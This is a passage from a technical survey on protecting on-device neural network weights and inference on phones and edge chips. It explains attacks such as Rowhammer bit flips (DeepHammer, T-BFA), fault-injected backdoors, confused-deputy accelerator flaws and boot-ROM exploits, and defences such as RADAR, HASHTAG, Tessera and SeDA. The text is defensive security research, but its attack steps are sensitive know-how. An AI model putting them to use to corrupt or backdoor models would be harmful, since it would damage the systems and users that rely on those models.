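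Paul and Zuzak tested four small networks for recognising spoken keywords, people, objects and handwritten digits. They used an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller whose older Cortex-M4 core has no TrustZone-M. For each network they made 100 altered versions with each of three attacks: a BadNets backdoor, retraining of the last layer on wrong labels, and bit flips in four weights of the last layer. The table gives averages over the four networks.

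| Recordings per check | Backdoors detected | Retrained last layers detected | Bit flips detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70.5% | 54.8% | 16.8% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With five recordings, MichScan detected even single flipped bits in an early layer of the digit network. Paul and Zuzak attribute the poor results with three recordings to the test's minimum sample size of five. That could explain the missed attacks, but it is unlikely to explain the false alarms. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a valid test should almost never raise a false alarm, however few recordings it uses. A rate of 51% suggests that the new recordings differed from the old ones for some reason other than an attack, or that the calculation was wrong. Either problem would also cast doubt on the perfect scores.

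The sample is also too small to show that false alarms are very rare. Zero false alarms in 800 tests is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%, or about five a day for a device that checks once a minute.

The customer has to record a new template for every device and after every update, and the model must not have been tampered with beforehand. A failing component or a change in temperature can also alter power consumption, so an alarm does not reveal the cause. In the experiments, the microcontroller sent a signal before and after each layer to mark its place in the recording. Paul and Zuzak suggest ways to avoid these signals but did not test them.

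MichScan can detect physical faults that VeCoDI excludes, but it checks the model on only one fixed input. An attacker who knew that input could restore the original weights whenever it appeared, like the electricity meters that reload the correct program before an inspection. For an attack that changes only four weights, the device would need to store only four numbers and a short piece of code to recognise the input.

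## Bit flips and memory tampering: checksums, Tessera and SeDA

ASGARD, TZ-LLM and VeCoDI all stop hostile software from writing to a model's memory, but an attacker can change memory without writing to it, by disturbing the chip electrically until some bits flip. The attacker can do this with equipment held near the device or, in some cases, from an ordinary program. A handful of flips can ruin a network if the attacker picks the right bits.

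### How far one bit can move a weight

Networks on phones often store each weight as an 8-bit signed integer. Its bits *b₇* to *b₀* represent the number

*w = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀*

which the network multiplies by a fixed scale factor. In this format, 5 is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, which hardly matters. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so a weight altered like this can outweigh many of its neighbours.

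Floating-point weights are more fragile because some of their bits hold an exponent. A 32-bit weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, which represents 2¹²⁶⁻¹²⁷, or 2⁻¹. Flipping the exponent's top bit changes the stored exponent to 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared number formats by loading pieces of four image classifiers into a 4 MB memory chip and firing a single electromagnetic pulse at it. On average, a pulse changed between 6.0% and 7.5% of the bits, depending on the format. They then ran the damaged models on a desktop GPU. The floating-point models lost almost all their accuracy, while the 8-bit version of the classifier VGG-11 still labelled around 70% of images correctly, about as many as before the damage.

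### DeepHammer and T-BFA

An 8-bit network can survive many random bit flips. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that flipping 100 random bits lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 by less than one percentage point. They then flipped deliberately chosen bits with Rowhammer, an attack on DRAM, the usual type of main memory.

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession drains charge from the neighbouring rows. If a cell loses enough charge before the memory next refreshes it, its bit flips. The attacker needs access only to the neighbouring rows, not to the one that changes. DeepHammer works in four steps:

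1. The attacker hammers their own memory to find out which cells flip, and in which direction.
2. They use the model's gradients to rank its bits by how much a flip would increase the error, and select a few that could be placed on weak cells.
3. They release and reclaim memory in a pattern that makes the operating system put the model's pages on those cells.
4. They hammer the neighbouring rows.

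In tests on 12 networks, flipping 2 to 24 bits reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing within minutes. The attacker had to know the weights and run a program on the same computer.

In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) went further and let the attacker choose the wrong answer. They flipped 27 bits out of 88 million in a ResNet-18, which then labelled every picture of a hen as a goose. Its accuracy was still 59%, compared with about 70% for an intact model of this type, so a user might not notice the attack. They ran the attack on a desktop with an Intel i7 processor and DDR3 memory.

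Isolation does not prevent Rowhammer, because TrustZone's address controller and a hypervisor's page tables check which addresses a program accesses, and a Rowhammer attacker accesses only permitted ones. A protected virtual machine may be particularly exposed, because its pages can be anywhere in memory and many of them may be next to pages that Android controls.

### Evidence from phones and edge devices

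There is less evidence on phones than on computers, and it is older. *TRRespass* (2020) reports bit flips on 5 of 13 phones with LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X memory. The phones had a defence called target row refresh, which refreshes the neighbours of heavily used memory rows. The result does not show how common the weakness is, since two phones of the same model can contain memory from different manufacturers. The tests also did not target a neural network, so an attacker would still have to work out which bits to flip and move the model onto weak memory cells.

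Newer evidence for edge devices comes from an attack that involves physical access. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a USB accelerator that runs image classifiers for small computers. They removed the casing, held a coil over a sensitive spot on the chip and sent one 160-nanosecond pulse per trial. They ran 256 trials for each of three classifiers, once with the pulse during inference and once with it a second before.

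In 18% to 31% of the trials, the pulse cut accuracy from above 70% to below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The accelerator's software reported no error. In another 12% to 40%, the device failed and had to be restarted. Accuracy also collapsed when the pulse hit an idle accelerator with a model already loaded. A signature check at load time would have missed this because the model was corrupted after the check. The pulses did not let the researchers choose which label the classifiers produced.

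The most recent Rowhammer results come from desktop computers, servers and workstations. *Phoenix* describes an attack that flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 memory devices tested. *ROBBIN* (2026) uses Rowhammer to plant backdoors during inference and reports that hammering for 200 to 500 refresh cycles makes erratic bit flips reproducible.

Graphics cards are vulnerable too. Sims describes earlier work that lowered the accuracy of AI models on an Nvidia RTX A6000 (*New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*). Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors and reduces performance by about 10%, but newer attacks can bypass it. Amir (2026) reports that another attack, GPUThor, casts further doubt on that advice (*Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). None of these results measures the risk to a phone, which uses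 a different type of memory.

### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

Bits can flip after a model has loaded, so a device has to check the weights while it uses them. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), a defense designed against attacks like DeepHammer, keeps the overhead of these checks low by concentrating on the top bit of each weight. In the paper's tests, all 1,000 bits that the strongest known attack flipped on one network were top bits, as were 913 of 1,000 on another.

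RADAR divides the weights into groups and adds up each group to get a sum *M*. It keeps only two bits of the result as the group's signature:

*S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2* and *S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2*

The brackets mean rounding down. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes *M* by 128, which always changes *S_B*. Two such flips in the same direction change *M* by 256, which leaves *S_B* unchanged but changes *S_A*.

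Take a group with the weights 5, 12, −7 and 20. Their sum is 30, so both signature bits are 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of 5, turning it into −123, the sum becomes −98 and both signature bits become 1. But the attacker could also flip the top bit of −7, turning it into 121, which brings the sum back to 30 and makes the signature match again.

To make this harder, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If it subtracts the third weight, both flips together change the sum from 44 to −212, which changes *S_A*. RADAR also groups weights that are far apart in memory and keeps the arrangement secret, so an attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

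When a signature does not match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero and continues. This works because most weights are small. The table shows the results for attacks with ten bit flips.

| | ResNet-18, groups of 512 | ResNet-20, groups of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before the attack | 69.79% | 90.15% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 0.18% | 18.01% |
| Accuracy after recovery | 60.69% | 81.07% |
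| Added time | 1.83% | 5.27% |
| Storage for signatures | 5.6 KB | 8.2 KB |

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten flips on average. The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy of more than 69% for this network, but the best result for ten flips in its detailed table is 66.33%, with groups of 128. The times come from a simulated processor with eight small Arm cores.

RADAR mostly misses changes to lower bits. Li, Rakin and colleagues estimate that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and they propose a third signature bit to detect those attacks. The recovery step can erase 512 weights for each detected flip, so an attacker who doesn't mind being detected can still lower the accuracy.

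### HASHTAG: one byte for each sensitive layer

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves work by checking only some layers. It ranks the layers by how much changing the sign of their most sensitive weights would affect the network's error, then computes an 8-bit hash for each of the top few.

The hash uses a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It takes the weights *x₁*, *x₂* and so on in a secret order and updates a running value *h*:

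*hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ)*

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If an attacker changes a single weight, the input to *T* changes. Because *T* never gives the same output for two different inputs, *h* changes too and stays different until the end. The hash therefore always detects a single changed weight. If the attacker changes several, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of cancelling an earlier one.

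Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six networks 50 times each. Hashing one to five layers, depending on the network, was enough to detect every attack with no false alarms. MobileNetV2 needed the most, five, and hashing only three of its layers detected 96.2% of attacks. The hashes and tables took at most 1.3 KB. On a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer for edge devices, the check took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the inference time on the GPU.

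Javaheripi and Koushanfar also report that HASHTAG's relative overhead is 175 to 183 times lower than RADAR's. Much of that difference arises because they divided the overhead by the inference time on the board's main processor, where ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds on the GPU. HASHTAG also skipped more than half of the layers, whereas RADAR covers them all.

The 100% detection rate calls for similar caution. The threat model allows the attacker to know which layers HASHTAG checks, but the attacks in the experiments did not try to avoid those layers. An attacker who flipped bits only in unchecked layers would go undetected, although they might need more flips.

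### Where the reference values have to be

Both designs compare the weights with precomputed reference values, and both depend on keeping these values in on-chip memory that the attacker cannot reach. Li, Rakin and colleagues also assume an intact kernel. On a phone with a hostile kernel, a TEE would have to hold the reference values and the secrets used to compute them, such as RADAR's key and HASHTAG's order of weights. The TEE would also have to compare the weights and act on the result, since the kernel could otherwise suppress the alarm.

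Even then, the signatures are too short to protect against an attacker who can rewrite memory freely. Someone who replaces a whole layer has a 1 in 256 chance of matching its 8-bit hash. A 64-bit MAC would reduce that chance to about 1 in 18 billion billion. The 8-bit hash is adequate against a few bit flips that are difficult to cause, and it is stricter than the watermark in AttestLLM, which tolerates small changes.

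Timing is also a problem on phones because an NPU fetches weights from memory itself. If the main processor checks a weight and one of its bits flips before the NPU reads it, the check misses the attack. A circuit between memory and the NPU could check the exact data the NPU receives.

### Tessera: decrypting weights on the way to the NPU

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes such a circuit to keep weights secret. The weights stay encrypted in main memory, and the circuit decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as the NPU fetches them. Only the NPU's small internal memory ever holds unencrypted weights, so Android loses no memory to a secure region. To show the need for this, Naskar read all the weights of three models from ordinary memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier, using administrator rights but no software flaw.

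Tessera uses a standard cipher, AES, in counter mode. The circuit encrypts a counter made from a number unique to the model and the address of the data. The result, called the keystream, looks random. The circuit then combines it with the encrypted data:

*weights = encrypted data ⊕ keystream*

The keystream does not depend on the data, so the circuit can compute it while it waits for the memory. On a Jetson AGX Orin, Naskar measured 12.1 nanoseconds for computing a keystream in software and 38.7 nanoseconds for a memory access, so only the final XOR should add a delay.

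Naskar projects the 1.6% overhead from this reasoning, because nobody has made the chip. Naskar assumes that the XOR adds two clock cycles to every 128-cycle transfer, which gives 128/130, or about 98.5% of full speed, on any device. The calculation leaves out competition for memory and the pauses while memory refreshes. Naskar also does not explain how a developer can encrypt a model in advance if the counter depends on where each phone will put the model in memory.

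Counter mode hides the weights well, but it lets an attacker change them with precision. XOR works on each bit separately, so flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the weight:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted data in memory | 10110111 | 00110111 |
| Keystream | 10110010 | 10110010 |
| Weight the NPU receives | 00000101 (5) | 10000101 (−123) |

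The attacker needs neither the key nor the weight's original value. Choosing the most damaging bits does require some knowledge of the weights, but a public parent model may provide it.

Naskar calls this a critical gap and the most urgent one to close before anyone uses the design. Naskar attributes the threat to attackers with physical access to the memory, but the paper's threat model also includes an attacker who controls the operating system. That attacker could write to the encrypted data, which is in ordinary memory. Naskar writes elsewhere that Tessera's access controls address Rowhammer, but a Rowhammer flip in the encrypted data would reach the NPU in the same way. Tessera therefore gives weaker integrity protection than TZ-LLM, which keeps the operating system from writing to loaded weights.

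### Tags and hash trees

As a remedy, Naskar proposes storing a MAC, or tag, with each piece of encrypted data. The circuit recomputes the tag whenever the NPU fetches the piece and stops the transfer if the result doesn't match the stored tag.

An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory use, or 1 GB for an 8 GB language model, and about the same percentage to the traffic between memory and the NPU. A tag for every 512 bytes would take only about 125 MB, but the NPU would have to read all 512 bytes to check any part of them.

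A gigabyte of tags doesn't fit on the chip, so the tags have to go into main memory too, where an attacker can copy them. If data changes over time, the attacker can put back an old version with its old tag, and the two will match. A hash tree over the tags, like the one in Android's Verified Boot, prevents this if the circuit keeps the root value on the chip, because the root recomputed with an old tag wouldn't match the stored one.

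Checking a tag against the root requires reading more data. An 8 GB model has about 134 million (2²⁷) pieces of 64 bytes. If every hash covers eight values from the level below, the tree has nine levels, since 8⁹ = 2²⁷. A cache on the chip can hold the upper levels, but reading the lower ones still takes time.

Neural networks often don't need the tree. The weights do not change during inference, so an attacker has no older version to restore as long as each new release of the model gets a new key. The intermediate results do change, but in a fixed order. An accelerator can therefore work out how often it has written each block and include that number in the tag, instead of storing it in memory and protecting it with a tree. MGX, an accelerator design from 2022, does this, so the tags are its only extra memory traffic.

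### SeDA: one tag for a whole layer

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that remaining traffic. Its accelerator computes a tag for each block as it reads the data, combines all the block tags of a layer with XOR, and compares the result with a single stored layer tag. It therefore does not have to fetch a stored tag for each block. A network has few layers, so the layer tags fit on the chip. One further tag can cover all the model's weights.

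SeDA matches the block size to the portions in which the NPU reads each layer. Otherwise, the NPU would read and check some data twice.

Tags that cover more data delay detection. A layer tag reveals a change only after the NPU has read the whole layer, and the model tag does so only at the end of the inference. A device that relies on these tags has to hold back its answer until the last check has passed.

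Combining tags with XOR also creates a vulnerability, because the order of the tags doesn't affect the result. If two blocks have the tags 1010 and 0110, their XOR is 1100, and it is still 1100 if an attacker swaps the blocks. The layer tag would match even though the weights were in the wrong places. SeDA prevents this by computing each block's tag from its address, version, layer and position as well as its contents, so a block that has moved gets a different tag.

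Xuan and colleagues simulated a server chip and an edge chip. They modelled the edge chip, which has 480 KB of internal memory, on the NPU in Samsung's Exynos 990 phone processor. The table gives averages over 13 networks on the edge chip, compared with no protection. The SGX row shows results for the method used in Intel's SGX, which relies on tags, stored version numbers and a hash tree.

| Protection | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown |
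| --- | --- | --- |
| SGX method, 64-byte blocks | 28.29% | 21.10% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 12.63% | 10.95% |
| SeDA | 0.03% | Almost none |

With 512-byte blocks, the slowdown fell to 5.84% for the SGX method and 2.90% for MGX. The MGX result for small blocks is close to the 12.5% expected from the size of the tags. None of the 13 networks was a current language model. Those models spend much of their time reading weights while generating text, so they would probably benefit from SeDA at least as much.

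SeDA's encryption is less convincing than its tags. AES produces 16 bytes of keystream at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four different keystreams. To avoid adding three more AES circuits, SeDA computes one keystream and XORs it with several fixed keys to produce the four. The differences between them are therefore the same in every block. An attacker who knows the weights in one block, perhaps because the developer left part of a public model unchanged, can work out these differences. In any other block, 16 known bytes would then reveal the remaining 48. This threatens only secrecy, because the tags use a separate key and would still expose a change.

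### Faults inside the chip

Tags protect data in main memory, but an attacker with a coil or a connection to the power supply can also disturb the calculation itself. Naskar assumes that the accelerator works correctly, as do Xuan and colleagues. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that made a microcontroller skip an instruction in the network's last step, so that the network gave every input the same label.

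Hommes and colleagues developed a more selective attack, LATCH, on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They first studied how faults caused by an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in voltage alter the numbers in the processor. They then trained a network with a backdoor that makes it output a label of the attacker's choice when exactly that alteration occurs. The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the network is released, for instance through the supply chain. Without the fault, the network behaves normally, and the input image contains no trigger to find.

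LATCH changes no stored weights, so RADAR, HASHTAG and memory tags would not detect it. Freivalds' check could detect a fault in a linear layer if the check ran on a separate, undisturbed processor. It would not detect another version of LATCH, in which the fault occurs while the chip copies the input image, because the network then calculates correctly on the wrong image.

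## Flaws found in accelerators and in the secure side of real phones

The protective systems described so far rely on the accelerator, the start-up code and the trusted software working as intended. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published flaws in all three, in products already in use. Most of the researchers were seeking encryption keys or control of the device, not targeting neural networks. Researchers report tampering with a network's results through only one of the flaws, which is in the firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs. The others would also let an attacker alter a model because of the access they give.

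### Accelerators as confused deputies

A confused deputy is a component that can be tricked into using its access on behalf of a program that has less. An NPU can become one because the operating system's usual limits apply to the main processor. An app that tries to read another app's memory directly gets an error. If it instead uses the NPU to fetch the same data, the request fails only if the driver, the NPU or an IOMMU checks it.

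In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined whether a malicious app could exploit this. They built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a language model to help work out how an accelerator handles memory from its code and its behaviour while running. They studied accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six of the seven. By their count, this affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are listed as CVE-2025-66425 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

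The weakness comes largely from design choices that make inference faster. In slides for a talk with the same main title, Danduri explains that vendors let apps communicate with the NPU through shared memory to avoid the delay of going through the kernel. Some also give the NPU access to whole regions of memory at once. The main processor has separate page tables for each app, but the NPU has one set for all of them and cannot identify which app sent a command. So even if the kernel's memory is protected, one app could still use the NPU to reach another app's memory.

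This breaks the assumption that apps cannot access each other's memory. An app with write access through the NPU could change the weights of another app's model after any check at load time, though the reported result is only the access, not an altered model. The early layers in DarkneTZ and the whole model in AttestLLM would be exposed because they are in ordinary memory. AttestLLM relies in practice on an uncompromised Android, but an app would not need to take over Android first to carry out this attack.

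ASGARD and TZ-LLM should withstand such an attack, even if Rockchip's NPU, which both use, is among the six. Both are designed for the possibility that Android may send the NPU hostile jobs, and they use hardware outside the NPU to keep those jobs away from protected memory. An IOMMU can do this only if its settings are narrow enough. It blocks nothing if it lets the NPU reach all memory, and it cannot protect one app from another if all apps share the same permissions.

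Danduri's slides propose two repairs. The kernel driver could inspect every command before the NPU receives it, but vendors might first have to disclose how their closed-source software builds the commands. Alternatively, the NPU could check each memory region with the main processor before using it. The later paper proposes validating accesses on demand and reports an overhead of about 15% in a simulator. The overhead depends heavily on the task, and a listing of Danduri and Machiry's results gives 0.56% for a matrix multiplication but 47.46% for MobileNetV2.

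### Drivers and firmware

The seven vendors do not include Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung or Apple, which design the processors in most phones. *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* (2025), a talk at the CODE BLUE conference, describes a flaw in the Linux driver for the NPU in Samsung's Exynos chips. The driver can free the same memory twice, which can corrupt the kernel's data and may let an attacker take over the kernel. TEEs are designed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the kernel, so this flaw alone would not defeat them. But ASGARD runs the NPU vendor's driver inside the protected virtual machine, where a similar flaw could expose or alter the model.

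Google's June 2026 security bulletin lists two flaws, rated high and critical, in its EdgeTPU, another neural network accelerator. According to *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model*, by the security company CertiK, an attacker may be able to bypass the isolation between Android and the accelerator, run unauthorised operations on it, or access data stored there. CertiK does not describe an attack on a model, but its findings cast doubt on Moon and colleagues' assumption for ASGARD that the accelerator itself is sound. An IOMMU can restrict which memory a compromised accelerator reaches, but it cannot ensure that the accelerator calculates correctly.

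*FAARM* (2025) addresses a more direct threat to integrity. Some Mali GPUs start without verifying the signature of their firmware, a small program that manages the GPU's work. An attacker who controls the kernel can replace the firmware to bypass the memory protections, copy out data at more than 40 MB per second and tamper with inference results, with almost no loss of speed. At that rate, copying the 8 GB of weights in Llama-3-8B would take about three minutes.

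This attack undermines designs that lend the GPU to a TEE without checking its firmware. StrongBox, for instance, verifies the code and data of each job, but altered firmware could still make the GPU run the job incorrectly. In FAARM, the secure monitor verifies the vendor's signature on the firmware at start-up and checks the firmware's version to prevent a rollback. FAARM's drawback is that it adds code at EL3, the processor's most privileged level, as StrongBox does.

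### The MediaTek start-up flaws

On MediaTek phones, secure boot begins with the boot ROM, the permanent code in the chip. It checks the preloader, the first program in flash storage. Ledger, which sells hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, found weaknesses at both stages.

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes a flaw in the Dimensity 7300, a recent phone processor. Ledger's researchers opened the phone and disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses during start-up until they could run their own code at EL3. Between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded. At roughly one attempt per second, an attacker would need about 2 to 17 minutes on average. Code running at EL3 can change the secure world, the hypervisor and any model they protect. Ledger demonstrated control of the processor but did not alter a model.

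The researchers then used their access to study how the phone encrypts its data, which led to a second disclosure in March 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* that the researchers connected a Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke its basic protections in 45 seconds, without starting Android. They recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets.

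MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026), published on 2 March, gives a more modest account of the flaw, attributing it to a logic error in the preloader that may allow someone to read the device's unique identifiers. MediaTek rates the flaw as medium severity and lists 35 affected chips, but says the list may be incomplete. At the time, the company knew of no attacks using any of the flaws in the bulletin. The bulletin uses the number CVE-2026-20435, whereas Mitchell and some other reports use CVE-2025-20435. Ledger estimated that the flaw could affect 25% of Android phones, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds*.

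The two accounts are compatible if the phone derives its encryption keys from what the preloader reveals. Mitchell's report suggests that it does, since it warns that the flaw could affect any security software that relies on a secret starting value from MediaTek's boot process. Someone who learned that value could calculate the keys on another computer and then try PINs there without the phone's limits on guessing.

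Ledger originally also blamed Kinibi, a TEE operating system from Trustonic. In Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, Trustonic replies that the same version of Kinibi does not have the problem on other manufacturers' chips. It adds that not all MediaTek chips use its software, which suggests that phones with other TEEs may be vulnerable too. Trustonic did not have to change Kinibi, because MediaTek sent its own fix to phone makers on 5 January 2026. If Trustonic is right, flaws in the start-up code that supplies a TEE's secrets can expose them even if the TEE itself has no flaws.

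ASGARD and TZ-LLM both rely on a storage key that never leaves the TEE, and this flaw puts that assumption at risk. If a phone derived the key from the exposed value, an attacker could decrypt the model's weights. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) rates the flaw 4.6 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. That rating is fair for the flaw itself. But if the TEE verifies its stored model with a MAC, an attacker with the stolen key could also pass off altered weights as genuine, though a developer's digital signature would still expose the change.

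### The Qualcomm boot ROM flaw

In spring 2026, researchers at the security company Kaspersky disclosed CVE-2026-25262, a flaw in the boot ROM of several older Qualcomm chips. The faulty code is part of Emergency Download Mode, which manufacturers and repair shops use to revive devices that no longer start. An attacker with physical access could obtain stored data, use the camera and microphone and, in some cases, take full control of the device. Kaspersky reported the flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it the following month.

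The affected series are MDM9x07, MDM9x45, MDM9x65, MSM8909, MSM8916, MSM8952 and SDX50, and Kaspersky warns that others may be too. Certo's *Serious Qualcomm Flaw Puts Millions of Android Devices at Risk* dates most devices with these chips to 2014–2019. The MDM and SDX chips are cellular modems. In a phone with a separate modem, controlling the modem does not by itself give an attacker access to the TEE on the main processor, where a protected model would run.

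Kozlov and Anufrienko (2026), in *Qualcomm BootROM*, list the security assumptions for one of the modems, the MDM9207, including that the boot ROM runs only verified code and that TrustZone restricts access to the memory of the chip's modem section. The flaw breaks the first assumption. It also threatens the second, because an attacker's code can run before the software that sets up TrustZone's restrictions. Secure boot and everything that depends on it, including a signature check on a model, can then no longer be trusted. The researchers attacked the chips' start-up process rather than a neural network, so here too, manipulating a model is only a possible consequence of the access.

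A software update can replace the preloader in flash but not the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon. Software that runs later cannot reliably detect an attack that has already taken control. OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability* reports that Qualcomm plans to correct the flaw in future chips. Owners of existing devices can only restrict who handles them and choose repair shops carefully.

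The need for physical access makes it hard to tamper with a stranger's phone, but it is a low barrier for the phone's owner, a reseller or a repair shop, or for someone attacking a camera in a public place. A developer who wants to protect a model from the phone's owner therefore has more reason to worry about these flaws than the owner does.

### Getting repairs onto phones

MediaTek had to write the repair for its preloader, each phone maker had to include it in an update for each model, and the owner had to install that update. Ledger disclosed the details more than two months after phone makers received the repair, but a phone whose maker no longer issues updates may never get it. The phone must also refuse to start the old preloader, or an attacker with physical access could undo the repair by rolling back to it.

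An app developer cannot repair a phone's TEE, but a server that uses remote attestation can reject vulnerable system versions and stop sending models to phones that run them. This does not help against a boot ROM flaw that lets an attacker falsify the attestation report, and it does not remove models already on those phones.

Trusted applications need updates too. *Not To Be Trusted* examines a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S and describes an earlier flaw in keyinstall, a trusted application that MediaTek supplies and Xiaomi includes on all its devices. The application treated some data as the wrong type, which let an attacker in the normal world write to memory of their choice inside it. The TEE kernel should still have protected a model in another trusted application, but the attacker could then have looked for a flaw in that kernel from inside the secure world.

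A separate security chip protects keys better than a TEE does. According to Android Authority, a TEE is part of the main chip, while Pixel phones, iPhones and many Snapdragon phones have separate security hardware, such as Google's Titan M2. A security chip could hold a model's key and version counter, but the main processor or the NPU would still have to run the network. An attacker who controlled the main chip could therefore read or change the weights once the phone had decrypted them.

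### Does a language model belong in the secure world?

The usual objection to running large models in the secure world is that it adds a lot of code there, such as llama.cpp in TZ-LLM. Inference software also processes prompts and images from outside, which an attacker could use to exploit its flaws.

*TEE-X* (2026) argues for keeping the whole model in TrustZone because designs that split a network or send work to an accelerator have known security weaknesses. It runs large image models on the main processor, divides them into modules to fit the limited secure memory, and speeds them up with instructions that process several values at once. The paper reports running times close to a GPU's. The accelerator flaws strengthen its argument, because a network that runs only on the main processor does not depend on an NPU's driver or firmware. The approach suits small and medium-sized networks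 better than language models, since Llama-3-8B needed minutes to process a long prompt without an NPU.

Line count alone is also a poor guide to safety. Ledger notes that boot ROMs and bootloaders contain far less code than the operating system and apps, yet both of MediaTek's had serious flaws. Hypervisors are small too, and CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's centre for computer security incidents, lists a flaw in MediaTek's GenieZone hypervisor. A missing permission check could give more privileges to an attacker who already had system-level access. ASGARD uses a different hypervisor, pKVM, but relies on it just as heavily.

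The privileges of the code matter more than its size. TZ-LLM limits the damage from a flaw by running its inference program and NPU driver without the privileges of the TEE kernel. A protected virtual machine adds another barrier because it runs the inference software outside the secure world. This makes it the better place for a large inference program, provided that an IOMMU confines the NPU. Neither arrangement protects the model's answers from a flaw in the inference program. To reduce that risk, a developer can remove unused functions, as Moon and colleagues did, and verify the model's signature before any complex code reads the model file.

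Certification can give outsiders some assurance that independent experts have examined the trusted code, and Google has obtained it for pKVM. The value of certification depends on which attacks the examination covers. MediaTek told Ledger that electromagnetic attacks were out of scope for the Dimensity 7300 because the chip was designed for consumer products, not for finance or dedicated security hardware.

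## Protected virtual machines on their way to products: Google's AISeal and Arm's CCA

On 7 October 2026, Google announced On-device AI seal, or AISeal, a protected virtual machine for the personal data that AI assistants use on Android phones. Unlike most of the research systems in the previous sections, which protect a model, AISeal protects the user's data. Google has not yet moved the model into the virtual machine. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer processor extension, isolates virtual machines more strongly than pKVM does. Researchers have run complete models in it, but only on a simulator.

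### What AISeal does now and what Google plans

An assistant that plans a user's day needs emails, messages and calendar entries from many apps. Ang and Jiang point out in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (2026) that collecting all this in one place makes it especially important to protect. AISeal keeps the collection in a virtual machine that pKVM isolates from Android, so an attacker who takes over the whole operating system should still be unable to read it. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) had already listed AISeal among the features of Android 17 in May, before the announcement.

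So far, Google has begun to roll out only the storage and has given no date for the rest, according to Sada El-Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, an Arabic-language news report.

| Part of AISeal | Purpose | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected database | Stores and indexes personal data, using Android's AppSearch library or a phone maker's own database | Rollout begun |
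| Inference | Runs a model on the data through AICore, Android's service for on-device models | Planned |
| AI agents | Combine the data with a model's answers to carry out tasks | Planned |
| Direct access to the NPU | Speeds up inference inside the virtual machine | Planned |

Once all the parts are in place, an assistant could look up a user's appointments, summarise them inside the virtual machine and send out only the summary. The calendar app would presumably still keep its own copy in Android, so AISeal would mainly protect the combined data and whatever the assistant infers from it.

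Ang and Jiang put all these services into one shared virtual machine to save memory and battery power. pKVM isolates that machine from Android, but it does not isolate the services inside from one another. For that, they depend on the access controls of the virtual machine's operating system, and a flaw in its kernel could expose all of them. Moon and colleagues' ASGARD instead runs a single program in its virtual machine.

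Google has not named the phones that have received the protected database. MediaTek supports AISeal on its Dimensity 9600 Pro, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors will support it, though Google has not specified which ones. MediaTek presented the Dimensity chip on 15 September and expected the first phones with it soon, according to KSL's *MediaTek launches new mobile chip using TSMC's most advanced technology*. Whether a phone with a supported chip runs its assistant inside AISeal depends on the phone maker.

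The underlying virtualization software is much more common. According to Slashdot's *Android 15's Virtual Machine Mandate is Aimed at Improving Security*, Google requires it on all new mobile chips that launch with Android 15, such as the Snapdragon 8 Elite and the Dimensity 9400.

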